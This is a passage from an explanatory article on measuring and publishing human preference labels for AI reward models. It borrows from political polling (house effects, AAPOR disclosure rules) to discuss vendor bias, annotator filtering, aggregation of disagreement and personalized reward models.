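Here $\alpha_t$ is true support for the governing Coalition that day, and $\delta_j$ is the organization's house effect.

Polls alone show how far organizations differ from each other, but not how far any of them is from the truth, because adding three points to true support on every day and subtracting three from every house effect would leave all the predicted poll results unchanged. Jackman solved this by fixing support on the last day at the election result, 52.74%. The estimated house effects then ranged from 5.7 points too low for an internet poll to 0.1 too high for a telephone poll. The average was 2.8 points too low, so assuming that the errors canceled out would have produced an estimate that was wrong by about that much.

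Preference labels can't be checked against an outcome the way polls can be checked against an election result. The developer can measure the gap between the vendors using pairs that both label, but must choose a reference to correct the labels against. This could be the policy team's own labels if the data should reflect a company policy, or labels from a smaller, carefully recruited sample of users if it should reflect users' opinions. Without a reference, the developer can only make the two vendors' labels comparable.

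The adjustment belongs on whatever feature the vendors treat differently. For length, the reward model becomes

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = r_A - r_B + \delta_v(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for the longer response and 0 for the shorter one. Suppose Vendor 1 chooses the longer response 55% of the time and Vendor 2 chooses it 45% of the time on the same pairs. If Vendor 1 is the reference and every pair behaves like the average, $\delta$ for Vendor 2 is −0.40. Including this term during training keeps Vendor 2's extra dislike of length out of the scores $r$.

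If the vendors recruited different kinds of people, however, the correction removes a real difference in taste along with the differences in training. It also becomes outdated when a vendor changes its methods. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (freerangestats.info, 2017) handles this by letting one pollster's house effect change after it added an online sample. A developer can do the same if every batch includes some shared pairs.

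### Collect more labels, and filter with care

Averaging more labels reduces random variation, but slowly when people only slightly prefer one response to the other. If each label has a 60% chance of favoring the better-liked response, the majority of three labels picks that response 65% of the time. Eleven labels raise this to 75%, and 25 labels to 85%. When people have no preference, more labels only give a more precise estimate of 50%.

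A tie option is cheaper, and people used it often in the data from Bansal and colleagues. People seem less willing to admit that they can't judge. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment that offered half of the labelers a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the distribution of labels didn't change. Chew and colleagues also recommend shorter sessions, breaks and a random order of items to reduce inconsistency during labeling.

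Filtering out annotators costs even less, but it can remove people with a real minority preference. Suppose 80% of annotators like long answers, 20% like short ones, and everyone follows their own preference 90% of the time. If a vendor drops anyone who usually disagrees with the majority, it will remove most of the annotators who like short answers.

| | Choices favoring the long answer | Agreement between two annotators |
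|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 74% | 62% |
| After filtering | 90% | 82% |

Agreement rose only because the vendor removed everyone who likes short answers, so the increase isn't evidence of better quality. Those annotators would have repeated their own choices as often as the rest, so a test based on repeated pairs would have kept them. Consistency measures need checking too, because the one behind the doubtful 18.6% reversal figure may have mostly penalized permissive annotators.

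### Keep real differences and decide how to combine them

If 60% of people steadily prefer the long carpet answer and 40% the short one, the developer should store those shares instead of a majority label. Kraus and Kroll recommend evaluating models on such data with measures that compare whole distributions, such as cross-entropy. A model that predicts 60% support and one that predicts 99% get the same score under ordinary accuracy.

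The shares don't determine what the assistant should do. The developer could follow the majority, let users choose a length, or look for a third answer that both groups find acceptable. Each choice favors somebody, so the developer should publish the rule and the reason for it.

If the annotators don't resemble the intended users, weighting can change how much each group counts. Eckman and colleagues describe a method called population-aligned instance replication, which copies labels from groups with too few annotators. In their simulation, one dataset had six labels per tweet from one type of annotator and three from another, so they counted each of the three twice. Copying adds no information, and it doubles the influence of any careless annotator in the smaller group. The method also depends on accurate background data, which some crowdworkers falsify to protect their privacy. If the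 smaller group had different instructions, weighting would amplify the effect of the wording.

### Personalized models can't identify the cause

A personalized reward model predicts what each person will prefer, but it can't separate their values from everything else that affects their choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a model that infers a "human type" from a person's earlier comparisons, using only numerical descriptions of the responses and a record of which one the person chose. It would therefore assign the same type to someone who likes thorough answers and someone whose guidelines required choosing them.

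Accurate predictions of the test labels wouldn't reveal the mistake, because annotators normally follow the same guidelines when they label the test data. The mistake would appear only when the second person used the assistant at home and got long answers they never wanted. Distributional preference learning has the same limitation, because it estimates how much scores vary but not why.

Lasting agreement between particular annotators doesn't prove that they share a preference. Chew and colleagues treat such patterns as evidence of individual interpretations, but warn that they can also come from shared guidelines or a shared shortcut. A developer could fit a personalized model to each person's labels under one wording of the instructions and test it on their labels under another. If the personalized models no longer did better than a general model, the apparent types of annotator probably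 came from the wording.

A model's failure to personalize doesn't prove that people agree. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), a small language model that was given a user's past choices predicted new ones with 53.33% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Telling it to pay attention to which responses the user had chosen raised its accuracy only to 53.97%.

### What to publish

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has a detailed disclosure standard for surveys. AI developers do not have to follow it, but most of AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) is easy to apply to preference data.

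| AAPOR requires | Equivalent for preference labels |
|---|---|
| Exact wording and presentation, instructions, and earlier context likely to affect answers | Every version of the guidelines, examples and messages to annotators, plus the order of tasks |
| Sponsor and organization that did the work | Developer and each vendor |
| Population, recruitment and payment | Whose judgment the labels express, and how vendors found, screened and paid annotators |
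| Dates, sample sizes and weighting | Dates of each version, annotators per pair, and any weights |
| Quality checks, exclusions and replaced data, or a statement that there were no checks | Attention tests, removed annotators, dropped ties and edited labels |
| Number of human coders and any agreement figures, for content analysis | Agreement before and after filtering |
| Uses of AI and how people checked them | AI-written labels and suggestions shown to annotators |

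AAPOR requires researchers to publish these items with their results and to answer requests for other details, including how they trained and supervised coders, within 30 days. It strongly encourages screenshots but doesn't require them. They should be mandatory for preference labels, because the layout alone can change the answers. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published screenshots of the InstructGPT labeling interface in 2022.

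Survey organizations can also join a program whose members agree to publish such details as soon as they release a report, according to AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Disclosure Elements* (2021). Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that polls by the program's members are more accurate. This doesn't prove that disclosure improves accuracy, because careful pollsters may be more likely to join.

Machine learning started from a low base. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) found that about half of the papers it examined gave too little information to tell whether labelers had received any instructions beyond the question itself. Three preference datasets from 2025 do better in different ways:

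- *Omni-Reward* reports that three doctoral students in computer science did the labeling. They discarded 23% of items for invalid criteria and then 15% for conflicting preferences. This is clear disclosure, but the final 3,725 comparisons can't show how often people disagree, because the conflicts are gone.
- HelpSteer3-Preference names its vendors and describes its ranking rules and where annotators lived. But NVIDIA could only suggest that Scale AI might have trained people to give stronger judgments. AAPOR's rule on coder training would require an answer.
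- Community Alignment states that its annotators judged by their own opinions, so its purpose is clear. To interpret a difference between its five countries, readers would also need the translated wording and the recruitment method in each one.

AAPOR tells researchers to disclose when a data supplier withholds information about recruitment. AI developers could adopt this rule immediately and extend it to training.

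### How much disagreement to preserve

Eckman and colleagues advise treating labeling as measurement. They recommend piloting the task, randomizing the order of items, using several annotators, recording time spent and revisions, and reporting who did the work. Eckman (2025) also recommends adequate pay and instructions written at an eighth-grade reading level. These steps cost little compared with relabeling a dataset.

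Kraus and Kroll start by asking what kind of judgment the task needs. Counting how often a name appears has one correct answer, so they would resolve disagreement. Identifying political language draws on people's beliefs, so they would keep the disagreement. They would also keep it for tasks in between, such as labeling an ambiguous image, where guidelines can define the task well but people still reasonably disagree. In every case, they train annotators, run a pilot and fix the disagreements that come from errors or unclear guidelines. They then recruit enough people from the relevant population and choose measures that suit the task.

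Some researchers want to keep all the labels from subjective tasks because they think no annotator's answer is more valid than another's. Kraus and Kroll object that subjective labels contain mistakes too. Eckman and colleagues are closer to the first view, and write in their course materials that "disagreement is signal". That goes too far for a dataset with mixed instructions, where annotators can disagree systematically for reasons unrelated to their values. The sensible compromise is to store every original label without treating each one as a considered opinion.

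Kraus and Kroll's case study shows how easily a poorly chosen question can undermine a careful procedure. They wanted to know which of two filters better matched users' preferences about what a workplace AI tool should refuse to answer. They took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had flagged and asked 80 people whether each one called for a subjective or value-based response. Respondents said most of them did, so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter. But someone can think a question calls for a value judgment and still want the tool to answer it. Asking "Should the tool answer this?" might have favored the other filter.

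### Questions to ask about a claim of diverse values

1. Did the annotators report what they wanted, or apply someone else's rule?
2. Did everyone have the same instructions and screen, and have the researchers published every version?
3. Did the researchers randomly change the wording, and did the same people still disagree in the same way?
4. If the claim compares countries or other groups, did at least one vendor work with more than one of them?
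5. How often did annotators repeat their own choices after a delay?
6. Which labels and annotators did the researchers or vendors remove, and does the result hold with them included?
7. Could the same people have produced both of the supposedly opposing sets of labels?
8. Do the differences predict what people choose when they use an assistant for themselves, with no guidelines in front of them?
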